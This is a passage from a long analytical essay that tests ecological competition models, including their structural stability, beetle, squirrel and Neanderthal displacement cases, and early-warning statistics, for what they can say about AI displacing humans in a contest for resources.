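Adding a constant term to the AI equation also moves the threshold. Under strong competition, a small AI population dies out unless K_A exceeds 15. Suppose investors add 0.01 units of AI a year regardless of returns, and AI's uncrowded growth rate is 30 per cent. A fold at K_A = 13.5 then replaces the threshold at 15. People keep 9.1 of their original 10 units just below the fold but eventually lose everything just above it. Without the added investment, they would keep all 10 units at K_A = 13.5.

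### Whether zero has to stay zero

Ecologists have a good reason to set e to zero, because a closed population with no animals cannot grow. If we allow only models with this property, a nonzero e is ruled out, and small changes to the remaining terms shift the threshold only slightly. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam, 2021) makes the general point that structural stability depends on which class of models one allows. Even in ecology, the restriction fails if animals can migrate in.

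If the world's human population reaches zero, it stays at zero. A food supply that AI can't use would raise the growth rate of the remaining people. This would change m and so move the threshold without removing it, as in the earlier example of a resource that only humans use.

If H stands for people's share of resources, there is no biological reason for e to be zero. People with no other income can receive a pension, a charitable gift or the yield of land that cannot legally be sold. Such payments act like a positive e if they continue no matter how little people have. Fixed costs such as debt payments and minimum rents act like a negative e, at least until people have nothing left to pay with.

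The sign of e therefore depends partly on politics. A transfer also stops being constant if people can lose the power to claim it. If the payment shrinks in proportion to what they still hold, it only raises m, and the threshold returns. A transfer that preserves 1 per cent of people's original resources prevents displacement only in the sense that their resources stay above zero.

### A model in which nobody dies out

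Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, reach a conclusion opposite to that of the standard competition equations. Their model tracks the resources that populations consume, for any number of populations and resources, and they find that coexistence is always stable. For humans, AI and one resource R, an example of their equations is:

H' = r_H H (1 − H/(10R))

A' = r_A A (1 − A/(gR))

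R' = 1 − R − R(0.1H + 0.1A)

Each population has a carrying capacity proportional to the remaining resource, and one unit of the resource supports g units of AI. Without AI, the human population settles at 6.2 units. With AI, it settles at 5 if g is 10, 2.7 if g is 90 and 0.95 if g is 990, but it never reaches zero.

Two assumptions produce this result. First, in the human equation, a very small population grows at the rate r_H however scarce the resource is, because only the ratio of people to resource slows growth. Second, the resource keeps flowing in even when none is left, so AI can never push R to zero and the human carrying capacity always stays positive. Every population can therefore invade when rare, which rules out displacement without any need to calculate the stability of the coexistence state.

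The first assumption could suit people who gather what they need from a wide area where no one else takes it first. It suits a market poorly, because when electricity becomes expensive, each person faces the same price whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

Displacement returns if this assumption changes. Suppose the human population shrinks whenever R is below 0.2. If g exceeds 200, AI alone keeps R below that level, and a small human population dies out. Displacement also returns in the original version if people need a stated minimum. If that minimum is 2 units, they fall below it when g passes 190, but the decline is smooth and there is no bifurcation.

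Garvey and Fowler go further and argue from their result that the standard equations describe "antagonism, aggression and warfare" rather than competition, since competitors who merely share a resource might starve but don't fight. The R* model contradicts this, because its populations only consume a shared resource and one still eliminates the other. Garvey and Fowler themselves note that some resource models reduce to the standard equations if the resource settles quickly. Their model does establish that a shared resource is not enough for exclusion, and that scarcity must also be able to make a small population's growth rate negative.

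### Curves that look alike

The added constant changes what happens at zero, but a model can also be inaccurate because a curve is slightly different in the middle of its range. Fussmann and Blasius (2005), in *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure*, studied the curve that relates available food to the amount an animal eats. Biologists rarely know its exact formula, and several formulas fit equally well by eye. Fussmann and Blasius put nearly indistinguishable curves into a simple community model and got very different behaviour. The amount of extra food needed to destabilise the community depended critically on the formula.

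A textbook predator-prey model shows how large the effect can be. Let prey x grow towards a carrying capacity K, and let each predator eat f(x):

x' = x(1 − x/K) − f(x)y

y' = f(x)y − 0.1y

Raising K enriches the environment. Above a critical K, the steady state becomes unstable and the two populations start to oscillate. Three possible feeding curves all rise steeply at first and then level off near 1. They differ by at most about 0.1 for any amount of prey up to 10.

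| Feeding curve f(x) | Prey level at which predators break even | K at which the steady state becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 3x/(1 + 2.7x) | 0.037 | 0.44 |
| 1 − e^(−2x) | 0.053 | 1.07 |
| tanh(1.5x) | 0.067 | 10.1 |

The critical K varies by a factor of more than twenty across the three curves. It depends on how far each curve has bent away from a straight line at the break-even point. All three are still almost straight there, so ordinary measurement scatter would hide the differences between them.

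The break-even levels vary by less than a factor of two. Under the R* rule, these levels alone determine which competitor survives, so we can predict the winner fairly safely, even though the same curves are nearly useless for predicting whether the competitors' numbers will stay steady or oscillate.

*Food Quality in Producer-Grazer Models* (2010) describes the same problem in models of grazers and plants, where the uncertain formula describes how efficiently grazers turn food into growth. Some versions remain stable however much the environment is enriched, while in others enrichment drives a population to extinction. According to Aldebert, Nerini and Poggiale (2018), ecologists have widely studied assumptions that change the overall shape of a process but have paid little, though growing, attention to the choice between similar functions of the same shape.

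The corresponding curve for AI would show how fast its stock grows at each price of electricity or land. The curve bends early if firms gradually build less as prices rise, but late and sharply if they build at nearly full speed until a project becomes unprofitable and then cancel it. A few years of data from a period of cheap power would not distinguish these cases.

### What uncertain numbers do on their own

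Even with the right equations, poor parameter estimates leave a wide range of possible crossing dates. In the standard equations, people can't recover from low numbers once aK_A/K_H exceeds 1. Suppose someone estimates this ratio at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in its natural logarithm. If the estimate is off by one standard deviation, the true ratio is about 35 per cent higher or 26 per cent lower.

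The logarithm of the ratio has to rise by ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, to reach the threshold. That is 0.74 standard deviations, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is a 23 per cent chance that the ratio has already passed 1.

If K_A grows by 10 per cent a year and nothing else changes, the logarithm rises by 0.095 a year, and the best estimate of the crossing is 2.3 years from now. Two standard deviations correspond to 6.3 years either way, so the range runs from about 4 years ago to more than 8 years from now.

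A log standard deviation of 0.3 is also optimistic, because it requires independent errors of under 20 per cent in each of a, K_A and K_H, and no one has measured a for humans and AI. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of having passed the threshold rises to 36 per cent and the range runs from 10 years ago to 15 years ahead. Faster growth narrows the range in years, because the ratio moves through the uncertain zone more quickly. If K_A grows by 50 per cent a year, the original standard deviation of 0.3 gives a range from about one year ago to two years ahead.

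All of these figures assume that the threshold lies at a ratio of 1. With the fixed loss of 0.001 units a year from the weak-competition example, the fold lies at a ratio of 0.88, and the chance of having passed it is 38 per cent instead of 23. With a transfer of the same size, the chance is zero because the threshold no longer exists. More data on a, K_A and K_H would narrow the range but would not correct the error from assuming a threshold at 1 in either case.

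### Whether model error defeats forecasting

Philosophers of science have argued for over a decade about how much small errors in a model's equations matter in general, mostly with climate models in mind. Frigg and colleagues make their case with a thought experiment about fish in a pond. A demon knows the true law that gives next week's fish density from this week's, while an apprentice has a law that is slightly wrong. If r is this week's density as a share of the maximum, the apprentice predicts 4r(1 − r) for next week. The true law is a weighted average of that formula (90 per cent) and a similar curve (10 per cent). For any starting density, the two predictions differ by at most 0.005 after one week.

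Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities close to the true one and followed them under both laws. After four weeks the two spreads of outcomes still overlapped fairly well, but after eight they hardly overlapped. They repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were as misleading as in the first example.

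Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, failed a practical test. The apprentice opened a casino that offered odds based on them. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino did, each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes within a certain range of probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their original £1,000. Frigg and colleagues then repeated the game for all 2,048 starting distributions, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40.

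In a chaotic system, someone who knows the true law but has imprecise measurements can't predict the exact density, but can still give reliable probabilities. The apprentice's probabilities are unreliable because his law is slightly wrong. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They conclude that people who use nonlinear models for prediction should have to show that their model is structurally stable, since there is no general guarantee that it is in systems with more than two dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some higher-dimensional systems have no structurally stable systems near them.

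Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, ask how common the effect is. They accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes destroy its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos would, but dispute that a lack of structural stability shows this. As Lam summarises the objections, structural instability, unlike chaos, has no definite measure of how fast errors grow. It means that the trajectories of two systems have different shapes, and the difference could be too small, or develop too slowly, to matter. Almost any model can also look unstable if the class of possible changes is too broad.

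A small change to the R* model, which corresponds to competition equations in which ab is exactly 1, can change the type of transition. Let K_H be 10. If a and b are both 0.99, people decline gradually as K_A rises from 9.9 to 10.1. If both are 1.01, people disappear suddenly when K_A reaches 10.1 and can return only when it falls below 9.9. The first transition is reversible and the second has hysteresis, but in practice both would look like a collapse at a K_A of about 10.

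With the transfer to people, by contrast, a minute change to the equations decides whether the threshold exists at all. Lam notes that both sides agree structural error can be a real problem in some cases and disagree mainly about how common those cases are. He thinks a qualitative difference can matter even when no one can say how fast it grows, but also that requiring every climate model to be structurally stable might disqualify most of them. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

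The pond example doesn't transfer directly to humans and AI, because it depends on the weekly law being chaotic, and a model of two continuously changing populations can't be. A richer model with separate variables for energy, prices and political power could be chaotic, and the warning would then apply more directly. In the two-population models, the difficulty is narrower and concerns the threshold. Anyone who publishes a probability or a date for crossing it should have to show that the threshold survives small changes to the equations. Much less proof is needed to claim only that more AI leaves people with less in a contest for a fixed resource.

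### Which conclusions survive

Lam quotes a rule by the mathematicians Guckenheimer and Holmes that a system's properties are physically relevant only if they survive small changes to the system. *Sensitivity Analysis* traces a similar principle to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that a model's conclusions should remain approximately true when its assumptions are only approximately true.

To apply this rule, one can change the weak-competition equations in several ways and solve them again. Two of these changes are the transfer and the loss of 0.001 units a year. Another makes the effect of crowding among people nonlinear, by replacing H/K_H in the human equation with (H/K_H)^0.9 or (H/K_H)^1.1.

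| Change to the equations | K_A at which people are down to 2 units | K_A at which they have nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Transfer to people | 17.5 | never |
| Fixed loss | 16.5 | 17.55, suddenly |
| Crowding exponent 0.9 | 16.3 | 20 |
| Crowding exponent 1.1 | 17.6 | 20 |

In every version, people are down to 2 units at a point between 16.3 and 17.6. That spread is small compared with the assumed parameter error of roughly 30 per cent, so better measurements would improve this estimate most. Depending on the version, the point at which people have nothing can be as low as 17.55 or never be reached, so the form of the equations affects this estimate more than the measurements do. Forecasts should therefore state a minimum that people need and estimate when they would fall below it.

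Small changes to the equations also leave the direction of the effect the same. In every version, and in Garvey and Fowler's model, people end up with less as AI's capacity or efficiency rises. This result depends on people and AI competing for a limited resource. In Korinek's model, machines are productive and can support more people, and no small change to the equations turns one kind of model into the other.

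The invasion test also still works after small changes to the equations, provided that growth remains zero when the population is zero. Whether a few people could recover in a world full of AI depends on the sign of one growth rate. Small changes to the equations shift that rate only slightly, but near the threshold even a slight shift can change its sign, so the test is reliable only when the rate is well away from zero.

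Claims about reversibility are more fragile, because whether people recover once K_A falls again depends on whether ab is above or below 1, on Allee effects and on transfers. The claim that growth rates don't affect the final outcome is just as fragile, since it fails in Verhulst's form of the equations and also in the standard form once a constant transfer is added. At K_A = 20 with the transfer of 0.001, people hold 0.82 units if their uncrowded growth rate is 2 per cent a year and 0.41 if it is 8 per cent. The higher rate leaves them with less because in these equations it also makes them decline faster when they are overcrowded.

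A more thorough test than this table would add every term the modeller left out for convenience, trying each with both signs, and replace each curve with others that fit the data equally well. It would also turn fixed quantities such as K_H into variables with their own equations. If the threshold moves more under these changes than under plausible errors in the parameters, a probability calculated from the parameters alone understates the uncertainty.

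Such a test shows how much the models disagree, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, argue that decisions are more robust when people base them on their best estimates of real quantities rather than on whatever is optimal in an imperfect simulation. One way to check competition models against reality is to run them on displacements whose outcome is known, as researchers have done for squirrels and Neanderthals.

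## Competition models tested on known displacements: beetles, squirrels and Neanderthals

The best-documented displacements come from experiments on flour beetles. Thomas Park and his students at the University of Chicago spent about twenty years keeping two species, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, together in small vials of flour and recording which one survived. They could repeat the experiment as often as they liked, which is impossible with Britain's squirrels or with Neanderthals.

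### The same start, different winners

Park gave each culture a fixed amount of flour and kept it at a constant temperature and humidity. At regular intervals he counted the beetles and moved them to fresh flour. In the experiment he published in 1954, he combined three temperatures with two humidities to make six climates. One species nearly always died out, but in four of the climates the species that died out varied from culture to culture.

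| Climate | Cultures won by *T. castaneum* | Cultures won by *T. confusum* |
|---|---|---|
| 34 °C, moist | 100% | 0% |
| 34 °C, dry | 10% | 90% |
| 29 °C, moist | 86% | 14% |
| 29 °C, dry | 13% | 87% |
| 24 °C, moist | about 30% | about 70% |
| 24 °C, dry | 0% | 100% |

According to the review *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, one of Park's main results was that the performance of each species on its own in a given climate did not predict which would win in competition. For example, *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* reports that *T. castaneum* develops fastest in hot, humid conditions and *T. confusum* does best in slightly cooler but still humid ones. Yet *T. confusum* won most often in dry flour.

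Chance mattered because the cultures started small. When competition was strong and a culture started near the dividing line, a few chance events could put it on either side. In a later experiment, published in 1964, each mixed culture began with two males and two females of each species, so the death of one female halved a species' supply of eggs. The founders could also have differed genetically from vial to vial, but the review reports later evidence that demography may matter more than genetics. Park and a colleague found that populations that had won before were no more likely to win again.

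In *Species competition*, Desharnais, Edmunds and colleagues simulated one of the 1964 pairings with random births and deaths. They varied the rate at which larvae of the first species eat the eggs of the second, and ran the model 10,000 times at each setting. At one setting, the first species always dies out if the model leaves out chance. With chance included, the first species died out in 50 per cent of the runs and the second in 30 per cent, while both were still present after almost six years in the other 20 per cent. Park called such conditions the "zone of indeterminism", and within it even perfect equations could be used to predict only the odds of each outcome.

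### A successful model with the wrong mechanism

Park's last experiment, published with Leslie and Mertz in 1968, directly tested the role of the starting numbers. They set up 25 mixed cultures with every combination of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 adults of each species, all at 29 °C and 70 per cent humidity. To interpret the results, they used a discrete-time version of the competition equations, which was bistable with parameters estimated from the data. One species died out in 24 of the 25 cultures. *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003) reports that the model also matched the observations of which species died out.

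Leslie, Park and Mertz admitted that they did not understand why such a simple model worked so well. The beetles interacted mainly by eating each other's eggs and pupae rather than by competing for flour, which researchers did not fully recognise until 1970. The model could still fit the outcome because its equations do not specify how the species harm each other.

The remaining culture, which began with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, did not fit. By day 270 it held fewer than 10 adult *T. castaneum* and more than 100 adult *T. confusum*. Two similar cultures lost *T. castaneum* on day 510, but in this one *T. castaneum* stayed at between 10 and 21 adults for most of a year. Both species then surged twice, and both were still present when the experiment ended on day 960.

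Edmunds and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model with separate equations for larvae, pupae and adults. They raise the rate at which each species' larvae eat the other's eggs. At a rate of 0.028, one species always dies out, and which one depends on the starting numbers. At 0.032, a third outcome appears in which both species persist and their numbers rise and fall together every two steps. In these cycles, there are fewer eggs when there are many larvae to eat them. More intense competition therefore makes coexistence possible, the opposite of what the standard equations predict.

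They suggest that cannibalism in the odd culture increased slightly and carried it across this threshold. This is a guess, because Park's team counted only adults and there were too few data to fit the model. But in the model, changing one rate by about 14 per cent was enough to produce an outcome that the standard equations cannot produce with any parameter values.

The way Leslie, Park and Mertz got their numbers is discouraging for anyone hoping to locate a threshold in advance. Single-species vials give growth rates and carrying capacities, but measuring how much the species crowd each other requires putting them together, which starts the competition. Park could throw a vial away and start another, which would not be possible with humans and AI.

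### Squirrels: the right winner at the wrong speed

Disease had already affected which species was more likely to win in Park's first experiment, published in 1948. *T. castaneum* won 12 of 18 cultures that were free of a single-celled parasite, while *T. confusum* won 66 of 74 that had it. Disease also affected competition between squirrels in British woodland, but modellers took much longer to notice it there.

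*Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* reports that red squirrels reached their widest distribution in Britain around 1900 and then declined, slowly at first and faster from the 1920s, as the introduced North American grey squirrel spread. Competition seemed enough to explain the decline. *Infection dynamics in ecosystems* applies the invasion test to greys entering a wood full of reds, without disease or predators. Food, nesting sites and natural enemies set the carrying capacities, so the invasion threshold differs from wood to wood.

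A competition model can correctly predict that grey squirrels replace red squirrels, but with competition alone the replacement is slower than observed. Tompkins, White and Boots argued in 2003 that the missing factor was squirrelpox, a virus that greys carry. Infected greys rarely show symptoms, but the disease is almost always fatal in reds, according to *Squirrelpox Virus*. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* cites modelling in which greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus.

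An invented example shows how a virus can make such a difference. Suppose that reds die at a rate of 0.4 a year and, with plenty of room, breed at a rate of 1. Once greys fill the wood, the reds' breeding rate falls to 0.376, so their numbers shrink at 0.024 a year and take 29 years to halve. Competition that only reduces breeding can never make reds decline faster than 0.4 a year, their normal death rate. A virus can, because it kills adults. If it adds 0.576 to the death rate, the reds decline at 0.6 a year, 25 times as fast as under competition alone, and halve in about 14 months.

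The competition equations could fit this decline without including the virus if the effect of grey squirrels on red squirrels were set at almost twice its true value. The implied breeding rate would be below zero, which is impossible, but only separate records of births and deaths would reveal that.

The error would also lead to the wrong remedy. If infections fall in proportion to the number of greys, saving the last reds would require removing more than half of the greys, but only 4 per cent if the reds had a vaccine. Both models give the first figure, but only the model that includes the virus shows that a vaccine would help.

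Squirrelpox is absent from mainland Europe, but *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* reports that grey squirrels still cause red squirrels to decline there through competition for resources. Reds can therefore decline without the virus. The comparison is imperfect because greys in Italy also pass on a parasitic worm that lowers the survival of reds.

The disease models generally assumed that every exposed red squirrel dies, but *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* cites later evidence against this. If some reds survive exposure, a model in which they all die overstates the virus's role. A better fit to the speed of decline is therefore evidence that the virus contributed, but it doesn't show how much of the decline the virus caused.

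A species can also decline without a competitor. Red squirrels almost disappeared from Scotland in the eighteenth century, which researchers attribute to the loss of woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease. A model that attributed this collapse to a competitor could have reproduced the falling numbers but would have been wrong about the cause.

### Neanderthals and a tiny difference in death rates

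Neanderthals had lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans spread into Europe about 45,000 years ago. Neanderthals disappeared by about 40,000 to 38,000 years ago. The displacement cannot be rerun for comparison, and several incompatible models reproduce its outcome.

The simplest comes from Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, published in 1998. Neanderthals (N) and modern humans (C) have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number grows, and differ only in their death rates:

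N' = N(α − δ(N + C) − β)

C' = C(α − δ(N + C) − sβ)

Here β is the Neanderthal death rate, and s is slightly less than 1, so modern humans have a slightly lower death rate. The ratio N/C shrinks at the constant rate β(1 − s). As in the model of two populations living on one resource, a population with any advantage eventually wins, so the threshold is at s = 1.

Flores calculates that s was between 0.992 and 0.997, using an extinction time of 5,000 to 10,000 years and an individual lifetime of 30 to 40 years, so a difference in mortality of less than 1 per cent would have been enough to cause the extinction.

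However, his formula gives the time for the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. If the two populations began equal, Neanderthals would still make up 27 per cent of the total by then. Going from 99 per cent Neanderthal to 99 per cent modern takes about nine times as long. To fit that into the same 5,000 to 10,000 years, the difference in mortality has to be roughly 3 to 7 per cent, which is still small and which archaeologists would struggle to detect in bones.

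A known extinction can also be used to estimate the advantage that would explain it. Flores looks for support in toolmaking, where Neanderthals needed 111 blows in 4 stages and modern humans 251 blows in 9. The ratio of blows per stage is 0.995, which he finds curiously close to s. But the ratio of total blows is 0.44, and the model gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

### Culture that raises the carrying capacity

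In the next model, a species' competitive advantage can change. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) starts from the standard competition equations and lets each species' carrying capacity depend on its level of culture, such as the number and quality of its tools. Culture also depends on population size, because larger populations produce more innovations. Without a competitor, each species then has two stable states, a small population with simple culture and a large one with advanced culture.

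*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, a follow-up by Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), simplifies the link to a step, with the carrying capacity jumping from a low to a high value once an area has enough skilled people. They are most interested in the case where Neanderthals and modern humans are identical in every parameter, including their ability to learn.

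Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carrying capacity is 10 with simple culture and 30 with advanced culture, that each member of the rival species uses half as much capacity as a member of one's own, and that a population must reach 12 to sustain the advanced culture. If both species have simple culture, they coexist at 6.67 each. If a small group of modern humans then arrives with the advanced culture, their population can grow towards 30, and once it passes 20 the Neanderthals can no longer sustain a population. But if the newcomers lose their skills before they reach 12, their capacity falls back to 10 and the two species coexist.

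The outcome depends on whether the population grows faster than it loses culture. Similarly, Gilpin and colleagues found that a small modern population is more likely to exclude a larger Neanderthal one when population sizes change faster than culture. Since the species are identical in the model, Neanderthals would have won if they had crossed the threshold first.

The overlap in their needs also matters. For identical species, Wakano and colleagues find that a skilled population excludes an unskilled one only if the competition coefficient exceeds the ratio of the low capacity to the high one. That ratio is a third in the example, so with a coefficient of 0.2, about 4 units of Neanderthals would survive beside 29 of modern humans.

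An observer could easily have missed this threshold. In the spatial model, modern humans first spread as a sparse population with few skilled members, living among Neanderthals. A second wave may follow once skills become established. Because the first wave was sparse, it would leave little for archaeologists to find.

The speed of the spread does little to narrow the choice of parameters. Archaeological estimates put it at 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year into Neanderthal territory, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for later hunter-gatherers moving into land that was probably empty. Wakano and colleagues note that this is consistent with competition slowing the advance. In their formula, when carrying capacities are equal, a competition coefficient of b multiplies the minimum speed by √(1 − b). Any coefficient from zero to almost 0.9 fits the estimated ranges.

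Feldman, one of the modellers, told Stanford News that the result means a genetic change in the human brain isn't needed to explain why humans replaced Neanderthals (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016). A year later he co-wrote a paper that explained the replacement without a cultural advantage either.

### Replacement without any advantage

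*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models bands instead of individuals. At each step a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region, of either species, takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may fill the vacancy, but no Neanderthal bands move the other way.

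In this model, neither species is better at anything, yet modern humans always win because more of them arrive if they die out in Europe, while nobody replaces the Neanderthals if they die out. This holds even if migration is very rare, and for any size of African population. The outcome depends on migration being one-way rather than two-way, not on a threshold in the competitors' abilities.

When bands migrate in both directions, population size determines each species' chance of winning. If Africa has ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers migrate each way, Neanderthals win about a tenth of the time.

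Kolodny and Feldman then ask whether chance could have produced the replacement quickly enough. They assume that the two species overlapped for 12,000 years, and reject their model if 95 per cent of simulated replacements take longer. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject it only if a territory passed to another band less than about once in 500 years. They consider that rate extremely low, though the rates in recent traditional societies, 2 to 30 per cent a generation, include some that are lower.

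The test is also lenient because it counts only the period when each species makes up at least a tenth of the population, and leaves out the wait beforehand. In a Europe of 100 bands, a migrant band has a 1 in 100 chance of filling a vacancy, and its descendants then have about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. With one migrant for every ten band deaths, as in the main simulations, success takes about 1,000 replacements per territory on average. So although the model predicts with certainty who wins, it gives almost no information about when. If territories change hands once a century, the average wait is about 100,000 years, with a 5 per cent chance of it being under about 5,000 years and a 5 per cent chance of it exceeding 300,000.

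Kolodny and Feldman treat neutrality as a null hypothesis, without claiming that the species were equal. They argue that small advantages make little difference in small populations. Where hundreds or thousands of people were interacting, they think an advantage of up to 0.1 or even 1 per cent could have mattered less than chance. Flores's original estimate of 0.3 to 0.8 per cent falls between those two figures.

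They also question the cultural evidence. The tools of the two species in the Levant just before the replacement are indistinguishable, and the burst of innovation in Europe may have resulted from their meeting rather than caused the Neanderthals' defeat. Evidence that modern humans had reached a substantial share of the population and then fallen back would make strong selection in their favour unlikely, whereas drift produces such reversals fairly often. The archaeological record may be too sparse to show such a reversal.

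Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, find that Neanderthal populations may have been small enough to die out without any competition. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations in which only competition explains the rapid disappearance. Those simulations reject abrupt climate change and interbreeding as alternatives, which does not directly answer the small-population explanation. Each model shows that its mechanism could have been sufficient, but they all produce the same known outcome, so matching it cannot decide between them.

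### Why humans and AI are harder to predict

Park could tell that one species won 86 per cent of the time because he ran many cultures. A single culture would usually have given the same result as if that species always won. It takes about 20 cultures to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the other species win even once. Humans and AI will have only one run, so the outcome could neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 86 per cent.

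Models of humans and AI also have no earlier case from which to take parameter values. Squirrel modellers could measure litters and deaths in many woods and compare Britain with Italy. For humans and AI, the competition coefficients can be measured only while the two are competing, and early measurements may miss a harm that, like squirrelpox, does not act through the contested resource.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Biologists modeled red squirrels and Neanderthals because those populations were displaced. They less often model newcomers that failed to establish themselves or that coexisted with the residents, so a method that correctly predicts the known displacements could still predict displacement far too often.

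The largest difference between these cases and competition with AI is that people design their competitor. Beetles did not choose how readily their competitors ate eggs, and the traits of grey squirrels stayed much the same while modellers studied them. Developers can change an AI system's power needs or abilities from one version to the next, and governments can limit where data centres draw their electricity. A coefficient estimated this year may therefore not apply to the systems in use next year. The model of Gilpin and colleagues comes closest because carrying capacity changes during the contest, but neither species sets the other's parameters.

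Because people design AI, displacement by AI is harder to forecast but easier to prevent. Neanderthals could not lower the carrying capacity of modern humans or stop their migration from Africa, but people can still change both the carrying capacity of AI and the rate at which new systems arrive. A published forecast may lead them to do so. The predicted displacement might then never happen, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the model had been right.

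## Statistical warning signs before a threshold, and their limits

Every forecast so far has needed equations and parameter values that nobody has for humans and AI. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a pattern in data that appears before a threshold whatever the exact equations are. Their main candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as its stable equilibrium nears a bifurcation.

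### Why recovery slows

Take the fixed-draw model, in which AI takes a constant h units a year from people. Suppose that people have settled at their equilibrium when a bad harvest costs them a little. Let x be their distance from the equilibrium. While x is small,

x' = −λx

where λ is the recovery rate. The gap shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size after 1/λ years, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, call the return time. In the fixed-draw model,

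λ = r√(1 − 4h/(rK))

This is the slope of the regrowth curve at the level where the human population has settled. As AI's draw rises, that level moves towards the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. A small loss there hardly changes the population's regrowth, so the population recovers very slowly.

Observers rarely get to time the recovery from a single clean shock. Small shocks arrive constantly, so the equation needs a noise term:

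dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here σ is the typical size of the shocks and W is a random walk. Each year the shocks add σ² to the variance of x, while recovery removes 2λ times the variance. The two balance when

variance = σ²/(2λ)

After t years a share e^(−λt) of today's gap remains, so observations t years apart have the correlation

autocorrelation = e^(−λt)

As λ falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. Real systems never get that far, because the larger swings take them outside the range where the straight-line approximation holds. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two standard warning signs, and both can be measured without knowing r, K or h.

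The variance formula assumes that the shocks stay the same size. If a recession costs people a fixed percentage of what they have, the shocks shrink along with their holdings. In the weak-competition example, raising AI's carrying capacity from 10 to 18 cuts the recovery rate from 0.010 to 0.002 if AI stays at its equilibrium, and cuts people's holdings from 6.67 units to 1.33. With proportional shocks, the variance falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and it rises fivefold only when divided by the square of people's holdings. An observer who tracked the plain variance would therefore see it fall, when the expected warning sign is a rise.

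### Water fleas, a lake and yeast

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, tested the idea on laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They slowly worsened conditions for some populations to push them through a transcritical bifurcation, and kept conditions constant for others. In the deteriorating environments, four statistical indicators signaled the bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. The populations in constant conditions showed no such pattern.

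The constant populations were an essential reference, because without them the populations' early fluctuations, from before conditions began to worsen, interfered with the signals. Boettiger (2011) questioned what kind of threshold the fleas crossed, objecting in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, a set of informal reading notes, that the data lack the pattern expected of a transcritical bifurcation. The lead time of 110 days is specific to the experiment, since it depends on how quickly conditions worsened. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in nonbiological systems the speed of the transition partly determines how strong the signals are.

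*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test of the warning signs on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports the cleanest test of a fold. The researchers grew budding yeast on sucrose, which yeast breaks down outside the cell, so each cell lives partly on sugar released by its neighbours. Cells therefore grow about 40 per cent faster at medium density than at low density, which is an Allee effect. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture to fresh growth medium and discarded the rest, which acts like a death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, for instance, they kept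 one part in 750.

Researchers found the stable and unstable equilibria directly by starting yeast cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the yeast always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, it survived only if it started above a critical density, and at higher factors it always collapsed. A day of salt shock confirmed this pattern, as cultures at low dilution recovered and those at higher dilution died out.

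They then held the dilution factors fixed and followed at least 46 replicate cultures at each one for five days. The standard deviation relative to the mean more than quadrupled as the dilution factor approached the fold, starting to rise at a factor of around 1,000. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week, with most of the increase at factors above 1,200. Skewness, another proposed warning sign, showed no systematic change. Because conditions never worsened during the measurements, the experiment shows how close to the fold the dilution factor was when the signs appeared, but not how many days of warning they would give.

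Dai and colleagues measured a correlation time of more than a week from only five days of data by comparing dozens of cultures with one another instead of following a single culture through many recoveries. The same comparison isn't possible for humans and AI, because there is only one such system to observe.

Field data are less encouraging than laboratory results. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signs in either bird species. That result is hard to interpret because nobody knew whether the populations were about to crash. In laboratory experiments, researchers judge the signals after they know the outcome.

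### How long the human record would have to be

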